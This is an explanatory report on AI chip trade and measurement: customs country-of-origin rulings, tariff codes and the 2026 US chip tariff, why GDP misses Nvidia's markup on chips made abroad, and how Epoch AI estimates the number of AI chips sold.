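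*Country of Origin of an Analog Integrated Circuit* (2024), a ruling by U.S. Customs and Border Protection, concerns chips from the company 3PEAK. 3PEAK designs its chips in China, pays foundries in Japan or Taiwan to fabricate them, and has them packaged in China. The agency ruled that the chips were Japanese or Taiwanese, depending on the foundry, and the design work in China did not affect the result. Each die already worked as a complete circuit before it left the foundry, and the agency considered the packaging steps "minor processing".

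U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The country of origin of System-on-Chip integrated circuits* (2025) applied the same reasoning to AMD's Ryzen and EPYC processors three weeks after the Chinese notice. Foundries in the United States or Taiwan fabricate the dies, and plants in China, Malaysia or Taiwan package them. The processors' country of origin is the one where the foundry is located, so an American tariff on Chinese goods does not apply to those packaged in China. In September, the agency's *The country of origin of an integrated circuit* (2025) likewise assigned an Analog Devices chip to Taiwan, although its final processing takes place in the Philippines.

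AI chips need more elaborate packaging than most of these products, and one could argue that a B200 isn't a working AI chip until its dies and memory are connected. The AMD ruling weakens this argument, because AMD's processors also combine several dies with different functions, and the agency still found that packaging them was not a substantial transformation. A B200 with dies fabricated in Taiwan would therefore probably count as Taiwanese. However, each ruling applies only to the facts in the company's request.

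### One chip under each rule

Suppose a company designs a chip in the United States, has it fabricated in Taiwan and packaged in Malaysia, and ships it from there.

| Rule | Step that decides | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese notice, 2025 | Wafer fabrication | Taiwan |
| Recent US rulings | Fabrication of a working circuit | Taiwan |
| US decision of 1980 | Assembly | Malaysia |
| Country of shipment | Last departure | Malaysia |
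| Designer's home (not a customs test) | Design | United States |

The Chinese and American tests now assign this chip the same country of origin. Under the Chinese notice, the place of fabrication determines origin because fabrication changes the tariff code, while the US rulings depend on when the circuit becomes functional. A new packaging method could conceivably make the two tests give different results.

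A chip's origin matters much less once the chip is in a server. According to Atlantic Council's *Mexico can turn USMCA pressure into an industrial opportunity*, a server assembled in Mexico qualifies as North American under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) unless its foreign inputs include a complete portable computer, desktop computer or pre-assembled system. Foreign processors, memory and power supplies do not disqualify it, so a server could qualify even if every part came from China.

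According to Stein and Lovegren's Atlantic Council article, one manufacturer of AI servers in Mexico said that none of its more than 2,000 suppliers were Mexican, apart from providers of packaging, transport and services. Yet American records list the servers as imports from Mexico, with no separate entry for the Taiwanese chips inside.

### Tariff codes for AI hardware

The same AI chip can come under three customs headings on its way to a data centre. Customs classifies a packaged chip as an integrated circuit, a circuit board carrying the chip as a computer part, and a server containing it as a computer. The table gives the codes that the Atlantic Council lists for a typical server and its contents, with examples of other goods that share those codes.

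| Item | Code | Other goods under the code |
|---|---|---|
| AI server | 8471.50 | Ordinary servers and other processing units |
| Board with CPU and GPU chips | 8473.30 | Computer chassis and other parts |
| Working memory | 8542.32 | Memory chips for other devices |
| Power supply | 8504.40 | Power supplies for other equipment |

Many published trade figures are broader still because they cover the whole of heading 8471, which The Rio Times notes includes laptops. Opportimes (2026) puts American computer imports in 2025 at $251.0 billion, up 79% from 2024, in a classification that also includes magnetic readers and peripheral units. Mexico supplied $89.9 billion of this and Taiwan $85.5 billion.

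Nobody can turn these values into a reliable number of chips. A $3.3 million import of servers could be one rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs, or 330 ordinary servers at $10,000 each with no AI chips. Even a count of servers would not show how many accelerators each contained.

Estimating the number of GPUs in Mexico's server exports requires assuming a lot about what the servers contain. S&P Global's *Mexico’s Server Boom Reshapes AI Data Center Supply Chains* (2026) reports server exports of $82.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Dividing that by a Blackwell rack's price per GPU, $44,000 to $49,000, gives 1.7 to 1.9 million GPUs. But this assumes every server was part of a Blackwell rack. Ordinary servers would lower the number, and cheaper accelerators could raise it.

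Using more codes helps to measure AI-related trade, but not to count chips. The economist Michael Waugh used a language model to sort more than 18,000 product codes by their relevance to AI. *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026) reports that he rated 645 codes as highly relevant, covering $379 billion of American imports in 2025. They include refined copper, which data centres need but which also has many other uses.

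### The American chip tariff of January 2026

The United States has since created something closer to a code for AI chips. In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips and on products containing them. It applies within subheadings 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, but only to goods with a chip in one of two performance bands. Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* gives the limits:

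- total processing performance (TPP) between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,840, which puts it in the lower band. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* reports that the government's fact sheet lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as subject to the tariff.

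Importers using any of the three subheadings must now declare whether their goods are subject to the tariff, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. GHY's *U.S. Imposes 25% Tariff on Semiconductors Under Section 232* lists dutiable goods under the new line 9903.79.01. Unlike the ordinary codes, this line separates goods by computing performance.

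Records of duty payments would still be a poor source for a chip count, because they are likely to cover only a small and unrepresentative share of the AI chips entering the country. The bands leave out any accelerator that is faster or slower than their limits, and chips going to large American data centres, research, start-ups and several other uses are exempt.

The tariff did not change the American origin test. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), contains no new test. The duty on covered chips is 25% whether their country of origin is Taiwan, Malaysia or anywhere else.

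Origin could matter more under the broader chip tariffs described in the proclamation. UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* reported in November 2026 that the United States had not yet announced the rates for these tariffs. Taiwan's government said it had negotiated a zero rate for imports within a quota and a rate of at most 15% for imports beyond it. If other countries face different rates, importers will need to show where a chip was fabricated.

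A separate set of tariffs proposed that month would largely exempt chips and servers. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t* reports that technology from China would still face an extra duty of up to 10%. If customs officers apply the test from their recent rulings, a chip fabricated in Taiwan and only packaged in China should not face that duty.

### Counting the same chip twice

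Some chips cross the American border more than once. Epoch AI describes GPUs and other components arriving from Asia, leaving for server assembly in countries such as Mexico, and returning inside finished servers at a much higher value. Foxconn has used this route to supply Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project.

The round prices from the earlier example show what this does to the records. Suppose a chip enters or leaves the United States at $40,000 and returns in a server worth $50,000 per chip:

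| Route | US imports | US exports | Imports minus exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, Mexico, United States | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Taiwan, United States, Mexico, United States | $90,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |

The trade balance is the same on both routes, because the extra import and the export cancel out. But on the loop, the United States records $90,000 of imports to obtain $50,000 of equipment. It also records a $40,000 export of a chip made in Taiwan. The exports of all three countries would add up to $130,000.

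According to Epoch AI, American exports of computers and peripherals rose from around $50 billion in 2023 to an annual rate of more than $150 billion in 2026, while imports rose from around $150 billion to nearly $600 billion. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in exports to re-exports of foreign-made goods. If all of the extra $100 billion in exports came back inside imported servers, double counting would account for a little under a quarter of the $450 billion rise in imports, before allowing for any value added abroad. The real share is probably lower, since some of the exports must have stayed abroad.

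Trade with Mexico provides a check on these figures, and at first sight the loop looks much smaller. In the first four months of 2026, Mexico sold the United States more than $50 billion of computer equipment and bought only $2.2 billion from it, according to eNCA's *AI boom lifts Mexico tech exports, complicating Trump trade goals*. At that rate, U.S. sales to Mexico would be less than $7 billion a year.

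The likely explanation is that many of the goods going south are chips and boards recorded under other codes. Brookings' *USMCA has strengthened economic integration in North America* (2026) finds that computer and electronic products, a broader category, are the largest American export to Mexico, with a 21% share. Waugh also believes that some of the AI-related trade with Mexico comes from supply chains that cross the border several times. This supports Epoch AI's account of the loop but doesn't establish how large the loop is.

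Many chips go directly from Taiwan to Mexico and enter American records only once, inside a finished server. Davies, in *How Taiwanese imports are fueling Mexico’s record tech exports*, cites Bank of Mexico data showing $43.9 billion of imports from Taiwan in the first half of 2026, three times as much as a year earlier. To remove the double counting, an analyst would need to know how many chips took each route, which the tariff codes do not show.

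## Why do national accounts miss chips designed at home and made abroad?

American customs records leave out the chips that Nvidia sells from Taiwan to Mexico. That is right for a customs service, but the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) builds its trade figures on customs records, and its job is to measure what the country produces.

The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP), which statisticians mostly calculate from spending:

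GDP = domestic spending + exports − imports

National accounts subtract imports because domestic spending includes foreign goods. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) gives the example of an American shop that pays $500 for a Chinese sofa and sells it for $1,000. GDP mostly records the $500 difference. Subtracting the full import price is right for the sofa, because all of it was earned abroad, but wrong for an AI server, because Nvidia earned a large part of that price in California.

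### Trade without a border crossing

Statisticians can record trade when a good crosses a border or when it changes owner. Customs services record border crossings. Balance-of-payments statistics cover a country's transactions with the rest of the world. The sixth edition of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) manual for these statistics (BPM6) switched to recording changes of ownership. BEA's *Factoryless Goods Producers* (2014) explains that an export under BPM6 takes place when a resident sells a good to a non-resident, wherever the good is. In practice, statisticians can date the change of ownership by when the two parties enter the sale in their books.

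Under this rule, the example chip is traded twice before it reaches a server. TSMC's sale to Nvidia counts as an American import from Taiwan, and Nvidia's sale to the server maker then counts as an American export to Mexico.

How statisticians classify these two trades depends on what Nvidia contributes to production. A draft chapter for the newest manuals, UN Statistics Division's *Globalization*, distinguishes three arrangements in which the goods need never enter the company's own country:

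| Arrangement | What the company does | Owner of the materials during production |
|---|---|---|
| Merchanting | Buys goods abroad and resells them abroad unchanged | The foreign maker |
| Processing | Pays a foreign firm to transform materials | The company |
| Factoryless goods production | Supplies the design free of charge and buys the finished goods | The foreign contractor |

A factoryless goods producer controls a product's design and sale but outsources all its manufacture. The contractor's price covers materials and work but not the design. Under a general guideline in the draft, the design, research and branding that the producer supplies should be worth more than the contractor's fee, excluding materials. Nvidia appears to meet this guideline easily, since in the example it pays $10,000 for the chip, including materials, and adds a markup of $30,000.

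### The missing $30,000

These are the entries for Epoch AI's example chip ($10,000 to make, $40,000 to the server maker, $50,000 inside a server) under ownership recording and under current American practice:

| Entry | Ownership recording | Current US practice |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data-centre owner | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| US exports | +$40,000 | $0 |
| US imports | −$60,000 | −$50,000 |
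| Effect on US GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

The $60,000 of imports is the $50,000 server plus the $10,000 chip that Nvidia bought from its contractors. Epoch AI's shorter version nets off the $10,000 and gets the same result with $30,000 of exports and $50,000 of imports.

Under current practice, the accounts subtract the full $50,000 as an import, including Nvidia's $30,000. They don't offset this by adding the $30,000 as an export when Nvidia sells the chip, so the chip contributes nothing to US GDP.

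Epoch AI noticed the problem because American net imports of computing equipment were tracking investment in it suspiciously closely. That investment has nearly tripled since 2023, to roughly $400 billion a year. Other economists had read the same pattern as a sign that AI investment was doing little for growth. According to The Spokesman-Review, early claims that AI accounted for half or more of American growth in 2025 gave way to much lower ones, including an estimate of "basically zero" from Goldman Sachs. Any estimate that subtracts the full import price of a server also subtracts Nvidia's markup.

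The gap arises even if the server never comes to America. If the server maker sold it to a data centre in France, ownership recording would show a $40,000 American export and a $10,000 import, again adding $30,000 to US GDP, while current practice would record neither transaction.

Apple also designs in California and manufactures in Asia, but the accounts capture most of its contribution. An iPhone for an American customer is imported at roughly the price Apple paid the manufacturer, and Apple adds its markup in the United States. When Apple sells abroad, it usually does so through a foreign affiliate, which sends the markup home as a payment for intellectual property (IP). The accounts miss the value Nvidia adds because Nvidia sells the chip abroad, to an unrelated company, after foreign contractors have transformed it, and nobody pays separately for the design.

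### Four places to look for it

Epoch AI went through the categories of the American accounts that might plausibly have caught the $30,000.

Goods exports come from customs records, which miss Nvidia's overseas sales. The sharp rise in recorded computer exports mostly reflects re-exports of foreign-made equipment.

Figures for American intellectual property (IP) exports come largely from surveys of what American companies sell or license to foreigners. Nvidia has no such income from TSMC to report. American IP exports rose by $45 billion between 2023 and 2025, but about 65% of the increase came from Ireland, Switzerland, Luxembourg and other tax havens, while most of Nvidia's contractors are in Taiwan. The rise is also too small to account for Nvidia's chip designs, since the company made around $120 billion in pre-tax income in the United States between January 2025 and January 2026 alone.

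Other service exports include software, cloud hosting and research, but Nvidia sells finished chips, which are goods. Exports of computer-related services also did not jump around 2024 to match the company's growth.

Merchanting looks more promising, because a merchant also buys goods abroad and sells them abroad at a markup. The BEA already asks about merchants' margins in its surveys, so it would not need customs records. But a merchant must resell goods unchanged, and Epoch AI argues that Nvidia fails this test because it buys bare dies from TSMC and sells packaged chips. The argument is weaker where TSMC also packages the chips and delivers a finished product. Either way, the BEA's figure for all American merchanting is under $1 billion a year, which is too small to include Nvidia's profits.

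GDP does include what Nvidia pays engineers to design a chip, which statisticians count as investment in research and development. Epoch AI compares this to building a furniture factory, whose cost also enters the accounts. But the accounts would also include the furniture the factory makes, while they leave out the chips made abroad from Nvidia's design.

### Taiwan leaves it out too

According to Epoch AI, Taiwan adjusts its trade figures for ownership, as BPM6 recommends, and counts only the $10,000 that Nvidia pays to Taiwanese firms. It excludes Nvidia's sale to the Mexican server maker because both companies are foreign. If Taiwan recorded the chip's shipment to Mexico as a $40,000 export, Nvidia's markup would inflate Taiwanese GDP. Epoch AI relied partly on AI translations of Taiwanese documents for this, but the practice it describes is standard.

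Taiwan's choice is correct, but combined with the American one it leaves the $30,000 in no country's GDP. The hole is visible in the trade figures for the three countries, shown here in thousands of dollars and ignoring any materials that TSMC imports:

| Country | Exports by ownership | Imports by ownership | Exports under current practice | Imports under current practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
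| Taiwan | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| United States | 40 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| Mexico | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 60 | 90 |

Every export is somebody's import, so the totals ought to match. Under current practice they differ by exactly Nvidia's markup.

### How much growth is missing?

Nobody can observe the missing sales directly, so Epoch AI uses Nvidia's US-booked operating income as a proxy. It takes the company's worldwide operating income, removes one-off charges and reversals for unsold H20 chips, and multiplies the result by the share of income that Nvidia books in the United States. It then converts the results from fiscal quarters to calendar quarters. For the current fiscal year, it assumes the US share is the same as last year's.

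As a result, official figures have understated annual US growth by about 0.3 percentage points in recent quarters. This correction is substantial relative to the latest quarterly growth rate of 1.5%, but far too small to support the claim that AI accounts for half of growth.

The missing amount averaged about $30 billion a quarter in 2025, or $120 billion over the year, which is just under 0.4% of a GDP of $31 trillion. It affects measured growth only when it changes. If Nvidia's profits stopped rising, measured GDP would still be too low, but the growth rate would be about right. An error of 0.3 percentage points in growth means the missing profits are growing by around $93 billion a year.

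Adding the next four American fabless chipmakers (Qualcomm, AMD, Marvell and Broadcom) hardly changes the estimate. Epoch AI also had an AI agent look for similar gaps in all 414 detailed industries in the BEA's classification. The agent attributed $140 billion to semiconductors and about $4 billion to everything else. Epoch AI spot-checked the answers but warns against relying on the $4 billion figure.

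The proxy has errors in both directions. It will be too high if the accounts already capture some chips. Suppose Nvidia imports a chip at its $10,000 cost and exports it to Mexico at $40,000 for server assembly. Customs would record both movements, the server would return at $50,000, and the accounts would correctly credit the United States with $30,000. Some chips do pass through the United States on their way to Mexico, but it isn't clear how many enter at cost.

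On the other hand, operating income is what remains after Nvidia pays its American staff and other costs, whereas the missing export in the example is the whole $30,000 markup. Epoch AI accepts that this makes the proxy slightly conservative, because it leaves out the costs of coordinating production and shipping, and notes that design costs are already in GDP as investment. But by its own furniture analogy, the factory and the furniture should both count in full, so subtracting design costs from the markup seems to lower the estimate further. Profits are also in current dollars, while headline growth is adjusted for inflation, so a proper correction would need a price index for the missing exports.

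None of this threatens the basic finding, but 0.3 points is best read as a rough size.

The projection for 2028 is much shakier, because it assumes that the boom will continue at its current pace and provides no independent evidence that it will. Epoch AI extends the exponential growth of Nvidia's operating income and finds that the error would reach 1.78 percentage points by the fourth quarter of 2028. In today's economy, that is an increase in profits of about $550 billion a year, six times the present increase. To rise that much in two and a half years, profits would have to double roughly every year and reach about $1 trillion annually. That is more than four times Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, and two and a half times what all American buyers now invest in computing equipment each year.

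### The profit does appear in national income

Statisticians can also calculate GDP by adding up incomes instead of spending. In the United States this total is called gross domestic income (GDI), and in theory it equals GDP. GDI includes Nvidia's contribution, because the company reports its wages, profits and taxes wherever its chips were when it sold them.

Subtracting GDP from GDI does not isolate the missing value. GDI includes Nvidia's profits, yet it was 0.9% lower than GDP in the first quarter of 2026. It has larger problems of its own, such as people underreporting their income to the tax authorities, which the BEA can only partly correct. GDI data also arrive later and need bigger revisions, which is another reason most people quote GDP. The BEA publishes a simple average of the two, which should contain about half of the value that GDP omits.

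### Did the old rules already cover this?

Epoch AI says that BPM6, the IMF's balance of payments manual, already required the United States to count Nvidia's foreign sales as goods exports. But *Globalisation Merchanting and Factoryless Producers* (UK Statistics Authority, 2025), which the British statistical office wrote for its advisory committee, says that BPM6 did not specify how to treat factoryless goods producers because they were not prominent when the IMF wrote it.

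The British account describes BPM6 better. The confusion probably comes from the BEA's 2014 explanation, which Epoch AI cites. Its title refers to factoryless goods producers, but the BPM6 rule it describes covers processing, in which a company owns the materials and pays a foreign firm to transform them. A factoryless producer in the strict sense has its contractor supply the materials.

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Guide to Measuring Global Production* (2015) lists "fabless manufacturers" as another name for factoryless producers and recommends recording them as merchants. This followed the international industry classification of the time, which treated a company as a wholesaler if it outsourced all production and didn't own the materials. In the guide's example, a company designs an athletic shoe, buys it from a foreign supplier for 50 and sells it in a third country for 110,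 so its home country records net exports of 60. The guide's task force was uneasy about this because design contributed more to the 60 than trading did, and it asked countries to test an alternative.

How the old guidance treats Nvidia depends on the contract. If Nvidia buys dies and pays another firm to package them, it owns the main material during packaging, so BPM6's processing rule applies. Epoch AI is right about that case. If TSMC buys the materials and delivers a finished package, BPM6 has no specific rule, and the 2015 guide suggests recording the transaction as merchanting.

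The choice affects the labels and the gross totals but not how much value is missing. The table shows the American entries for Nvidia's purchase and sale of one chip, before the server arrives. The processing entries use an assumed split of the $10,000 into $4,000 for imported materials and $6,000 for the work.

| Treatment | US imports | US exports | Exports minus imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing, under BPM6 | $4,000 of goods and $6,000 of services | $40,000 | $30,000 |
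| Merchanting, under the 2015 guide | None | $40,000 minus $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Factoryless production, under the new manuals | $10,000 of goods | $40,000 | $30,000 |

Under merchanting, the purchase counts as a negative export, so the import column is empty. The $30,000 would have entered GDP whichever treatment the BEA had chosen.

The seventh edition of the IMF manual (BPM7) and the UN's 2025 System of National Accounts (2025 SNA) settle the classification by placing factoryless producers in manufacturing. Their home country records the full purchase as an import of goods and the full foreign sale as an export of goods. In the draft chapter's example, a sportswear company buys clothes from its contractor for 7 and sells them abroad for 28. Its country records imports of 7 and exports of 28, although the clothes never pass through it. Even if they did, they would not count as re-exports.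 Countries may also publish these transactions as a separate item, which would help anyone trying to distinguish chips made in America from chips made abroad for American companies.

### How far countries have moved

The IMF encourages its members to adopt the 2025 SNA and BPM7 in 2029 or 2030 (*Release of New Standards for Macroeconomic Statistics (BPM7)*, 2025). The target was the same in January 2026, when Sanchez-Munez presented the IMF's plans in *Implementing the updated 2025 SNA / BPM7* (2026).

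#### United States

In 2014 the BEA said it had no plans to move its core accounts to ownership recording, because its surveys did not cover what American companies paid foreigners for materials or what they earned by selling the finished goods abroad. Epoch AI found that the BEA's June 2026 manual still does not count such sales as exports.

Politics also played a part. In the same year, federal agencies were considering whether to classify factoryless producers as manufacturers in the North American industry classification. This was separate from how trade is recorded, but opponents linked the two. Public Citizen's *Comments Concerning the Proposed Reclassification of “Factoryless Goods Producers” in Manufacturing* (2014), for example, addressed both the proposal and the recommendations in BPM6. The government withdrew the proposal that August. Production Machining's *Factoryless Goods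 Producer Classification Proposal Withdrawn* called this "a resounding victory for actual manufacturers". Researchers at BLS, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, later pointed out that without their own category, factoryless producers may end up in different industries in different government statistics.

The BEA has also argued that the change would not affect GDP. A companion to its 2014 explanation, *Factoryless Goods Producers: Conceptual Impacts on U.S. Economic Accounts*, says that changes in consumption and investment would "completely offset" any change in net exports, since economic activity would not change. This cannot be right for the example chip. The data-centre owner spends $50,000 on the server however the BEA records Nvidia's earlier sale, so nothing offsets the extra $30,000. The accounts would now include Nvidia's activity, even though that activity would stay the same.

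#### United Kingdom

The British office has a team that studies the largest multinationals one by one, using company reports and direct contact. It already records the factoryless producers it finds as manufacturers, as the new manuals require, but it has found very few. According to the UK Statistics Authority paper, the office cannot say how common they are or what full adoption would do to the trade figures. It is considering new survey questions and codes on customs declarations that show the nature of a transaction, but how useful the codes are depends on how accurately traders fill them in.

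#### China

China has gone furthest with the data, though mainly as a country where contractors work for foreign companies. Yang (2025), in *China's Observation of Factoryless Goods Production and the Data Bridging Practices*, shows how the two recording methods give different results for an Apple product. A manufacturer in China acquires materials for 50, sells the finished product to Apple's company in Singapore for 60, and ships it to a customer in another country at a wholesale price of 100. Recording by ownership gives China a surplus of 10, while customs records show 100. If the customer is in China, customs records show nothing, but recording by ownership adds an import of 100, which turns the surplus of 10 into a deficit of 90.

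China's foreign-exchange regulator found the problem when it saw companies paying foreigners for imports that had no customs records. Since 2022 it has required more than 13,000 large traders, which account for about 70% of China's goods trade, to report monthly from their financial records. It uses bank payment records for the rest. In 2024 China's goods surplus was $992 billion measured by customs records and $768 billion measured by change of ownership.

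That $224 billion difference isn't a measure of factoryless production, because the two sets of figures also differ in timing and in how they value goods. The change of source in 2022 may explain part of the widening since then. The company reports don't break down their figures by country or product, so Yang cannot isolate chips or Apple products. When the regulator recently asked for such details, companies complained and the data were poor.

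Still, the Chinese system suggests that the American data problem can be solved. Nearly all of the gap appears to come from a few chip companies, so the BEA might be able to close most of it by surveying five firms instead of 13,000.

### Two ways to put it back

The BEA could follow the new manuals and record Nvidia's sales as goods exports. For each example chip, the US accounts would then show a $40,000 export to Mexico and a $10,000 import from Taiwan. The objection is that American goods exports would include things no American factory made. Opponents told the government in 2014 that the change would interfere with efforts to bring manufacturing back to the United States, since a rise in exports might just mean more production in Taiwan. Publishing the factoryless share separately would answer much of this objection, though journalists would probably still quote the total.

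The alternative, which Epoch AI finds conceptually cleaner, is to record the $30,000 markup as an export of IP to Taiwan, where contractors use the design, since the design is what leaves the United States. This would avoid describing Nvidia as a manufacturer. But it would depart from the manuals that the rest of the world is adopting, and statisticians would have to invent a payment that TSMC never made. Spending-based GDP normally follows actual payments, or estimates a price for something that plainly changed hands. Some of the markup is also probably a return on Nvidia's brand, software or bargaining power rather than on the design.

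A real royalty would remove the need to invent anything. If TSMC paid Nvidia $30,000 per chip and sold the chips itself, the entries would change even under current American practice:

| Entry | Nvidia pays TSMC to make the chip | TSMC pays Nvidia for a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data-centre owner | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| US exports of IP | $0 | +$30,000 |
| US imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
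| Effect on US GDP | $0 | +$30,000 |

Taiwan would record a $40,000 export of goods and a $30,000 import of IP, which nets to the same $10,000 as before. The physical supply chain would not change.

Either correction could take years. The BEA needed five to implement the previous update of the UN's national-accounts guidelines.

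## How do researchers estimate the world's stock of AI chips?

Even corrected trade figures would measure chips only in dollars, so to estimate how much computing power exists, researchers have to work back from the money to the number and type of chips. The fullest public attempt is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open dataset on the main chips of six designers. Epoch AI estimates that these companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, including more than 10 million that year.

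The dataset lists each chip under the company that designed or sold it. A B200 counts as an Nvidia chip whether TSMC fabricates it in Taiwan or Arizona, and whatever route it takes to a data centre. This avoids most of the trouble that customs officers and national statisticians have with chips made abroad, but it also means the sales figures contain no information on where the chips are now.

### Dividing revenue by price

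For Nvidia, Epoch AI turns the company's quarterly accounts into chips in five steps:

1. Take Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing products, which it reports separately from networking equipment.
2. Remove the few per cent that comes from software and cloud services.
3. Split the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors about the product mix.
4. Divide each model's revenue by its average price.
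5. Convert fiscal quarters to calendar quarters, assuming steady sales within each one.

The H20, the weakened GPU that Nvidia designed for China, makes a convenient example. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion. The calculation below assumes that 97% of this came from hardware and 13% of the hardware revenue from H20s, at an average price of $12,200:

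$102.3 billion × 0.97 × 0.13 = $12.9 billion

$12.9 billion ÷ $12,200 = 1.06 million chips

Reuters reported an analysts' estimate of about 1 million H20s for 2024. Epoch AI's estimate is similar, but the match is weaker evidence because Epoch AI used the same report when it chose a price range of $10,000 to $15,000 per chip. The same revenue would correspond to 1.29 million chips at $10,000 each, or 860,000 at $15,000.

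One difficulty with using prices is that Nvidia sells some of its GPUs inside complete servers. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s cost about 38% more than the GPUs alone, so dividing server revenue by the price of a bare chip would overstate the number of chips. Epoch AI thinks the error is modest because other companies assemble most of the servers, and it widens its price ranges to allow for the error.

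AMD's AI chips are harder to count because the company reports its AI GPU revenue together with its server CPU revenue. It disclosed that the GPUs brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but there is no comparable figure for 2025. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI guesses that GPUs made up 25% to 40% of AMD's $3.24 billion data-centre revenue. If they sold for $10,000 to $20,000 each, AMD could have shipped between 40,000 and 130,000 that quarter.

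Epoch AI combines such ranges by running Monte Carlo simulations. A computer draws a random value from each range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The published estimate is the median result, with an interval that contains 90% of the results. For most chips, the top of the interval is about twice the bottom.

The revenue method also relies on Nvidia selling its own chips. If TSMC sold B200s under licence, as in the earlier example, Nvidia would receive a $30,000 royalty per chip instead of the full $40,000 price. Dividing those royalties by the full price would miss a quarter of the chips.

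### Working out a price for Google's TPU

Google has so far used its TPUs itself or rented them to customers, so researchers can't estimate their number by dividing sales revenue by price. Epoch AI instead estimates what Google pays Broadcom for them. In 2025 Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips. Roughly 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom processors and the rest from networking. Google accounted for around 90% of the custom processor revenue, which puts its payments at about $12 billion.

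Neither company publishes the price of a TPU. Epoch AI adds up the likely cost of the silicon, memory, packaging, circuit board and testing, and then allows for Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price that is left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 sells for $2,500. The margin is an estimate and could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 65%, which would put the price between $2,000 and nearly $2,900.

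The estimate also depends on which TPUs Google bought. Its $12 billion would buy 2.9 million of the sixth-generation v6e at $4,100 each, or 1 million of the seventh-generation v7 at $12,000 each. Epoch AI estimates the mix from Google's product announcements and from conversations with experts, who say that production usually switches quickly from one version to the next. An error in the mix probably distorts the chip count more than the total computing power, because the more expensive versions are also faster.

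Outside estimates provide a partial check on the prices. One research firm's figures for three earlier versions are close to the cost model's, but it puts the v7 at $8,000. If the firm is right, each billion dollars spent on v7s bought 50% more chips than Epoch AI assumes. Two other reports put the price at $12,000 and $13,000, which supports Epoch AI's higher figure.

### Unit counts from Amazon and Cambricon

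Companies occasionally publish chip counts, as Amazon did in February 2026 when it reported 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI treats that figure as the total at the end of 2025 and uses analysts' production estimates to divide it into about 300,000 chips in 2024, 450,000 in the first half of 2025 and 650,000 in the second half.

Cambricon's 2025 annual report lists 117,436 units sold, including small, cheap chips for devices outside data centres. Epoch AI divides the 3.39 million yuan that Cambricon earned from these cheap chips by a price of about 471 yuan each, which gives 7,204 chips. Subtracting them leaves 110,232 units of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main AI chip.

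The 471 yuan price is inferred from the previous year's accounts, but this uncertainty hardly affects the figure for the Siyuan 590. That figure would fall by only 6.5% if Cambricon had sold twice as many of the small chips.

Huawei publishes nothing comparable, so its volumes in the dataset are a synthesis of outside analysts' estimates.

### How the estimates fared

Researchers can compare modelled numbers with company disclosures in three cases. The two Nvidia rows exclude sales to China and run to October 2025.

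| Chip | Estimate | Company's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2, to about the end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | +79% |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |

The Trainium2 estimate dates from January 2026, a month before Amazon's announcement. Epoch AI had good evidence, from satellite data and Amazon's statements, on two large data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana and Mississippi. It concluded that they held about a million Trainium2s at the end of 2025. To estimate the total, it had to guess what share of all Trainium2s the two sites held.

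The estimated total depends heavily on that guess. In a later version of the model, Epoch AI assumes that the sites hold 70% to 85% of the Trainium2s that Anthropic uses, and that Anthropic uses 60% to 90% of all Trainium2s. Multiplying the two ranges gives the sites between 42% and 77% of all Trainium2s. The model's median total is 1.9 million, with an interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million. If Amazon's figure and the estimate for the sites are both right, the true share was about 74%, close to the top of the range. The mistake was probably in the share rather than in the count of chips at the sites.

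This error nearly doubled Amazon's total but made up at most 5% of the world total. The 1.1 million surplus chips amounted to about 730,000 H100e, while the January release gave a world total of more than 15 million H100e, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported at the time.

For Blackwell, Nvidia's figure is Jensen Huang's six million dies, or three million packages at two dies each. Epoch AI's model estimates 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s, the later version with more memory. That is 2.54 million packages, or about five million dies, and the gap is too large for rounding to explain. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assumed prices that were too high, underestimated sales of cheaper Blackwell versions, or credited some Blackwell revenue to the previous generation.

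The close match for the H100 and H200 isn't an independent test of Epoch AI's estimate, because Epoch AI raised its price assumptions partly in response to Huang's count. Huang also said that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from the 4 million chips, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI calculates revenue of about $126 billion from Nvidia's accounts, which would mean about 5 million chips at that price.

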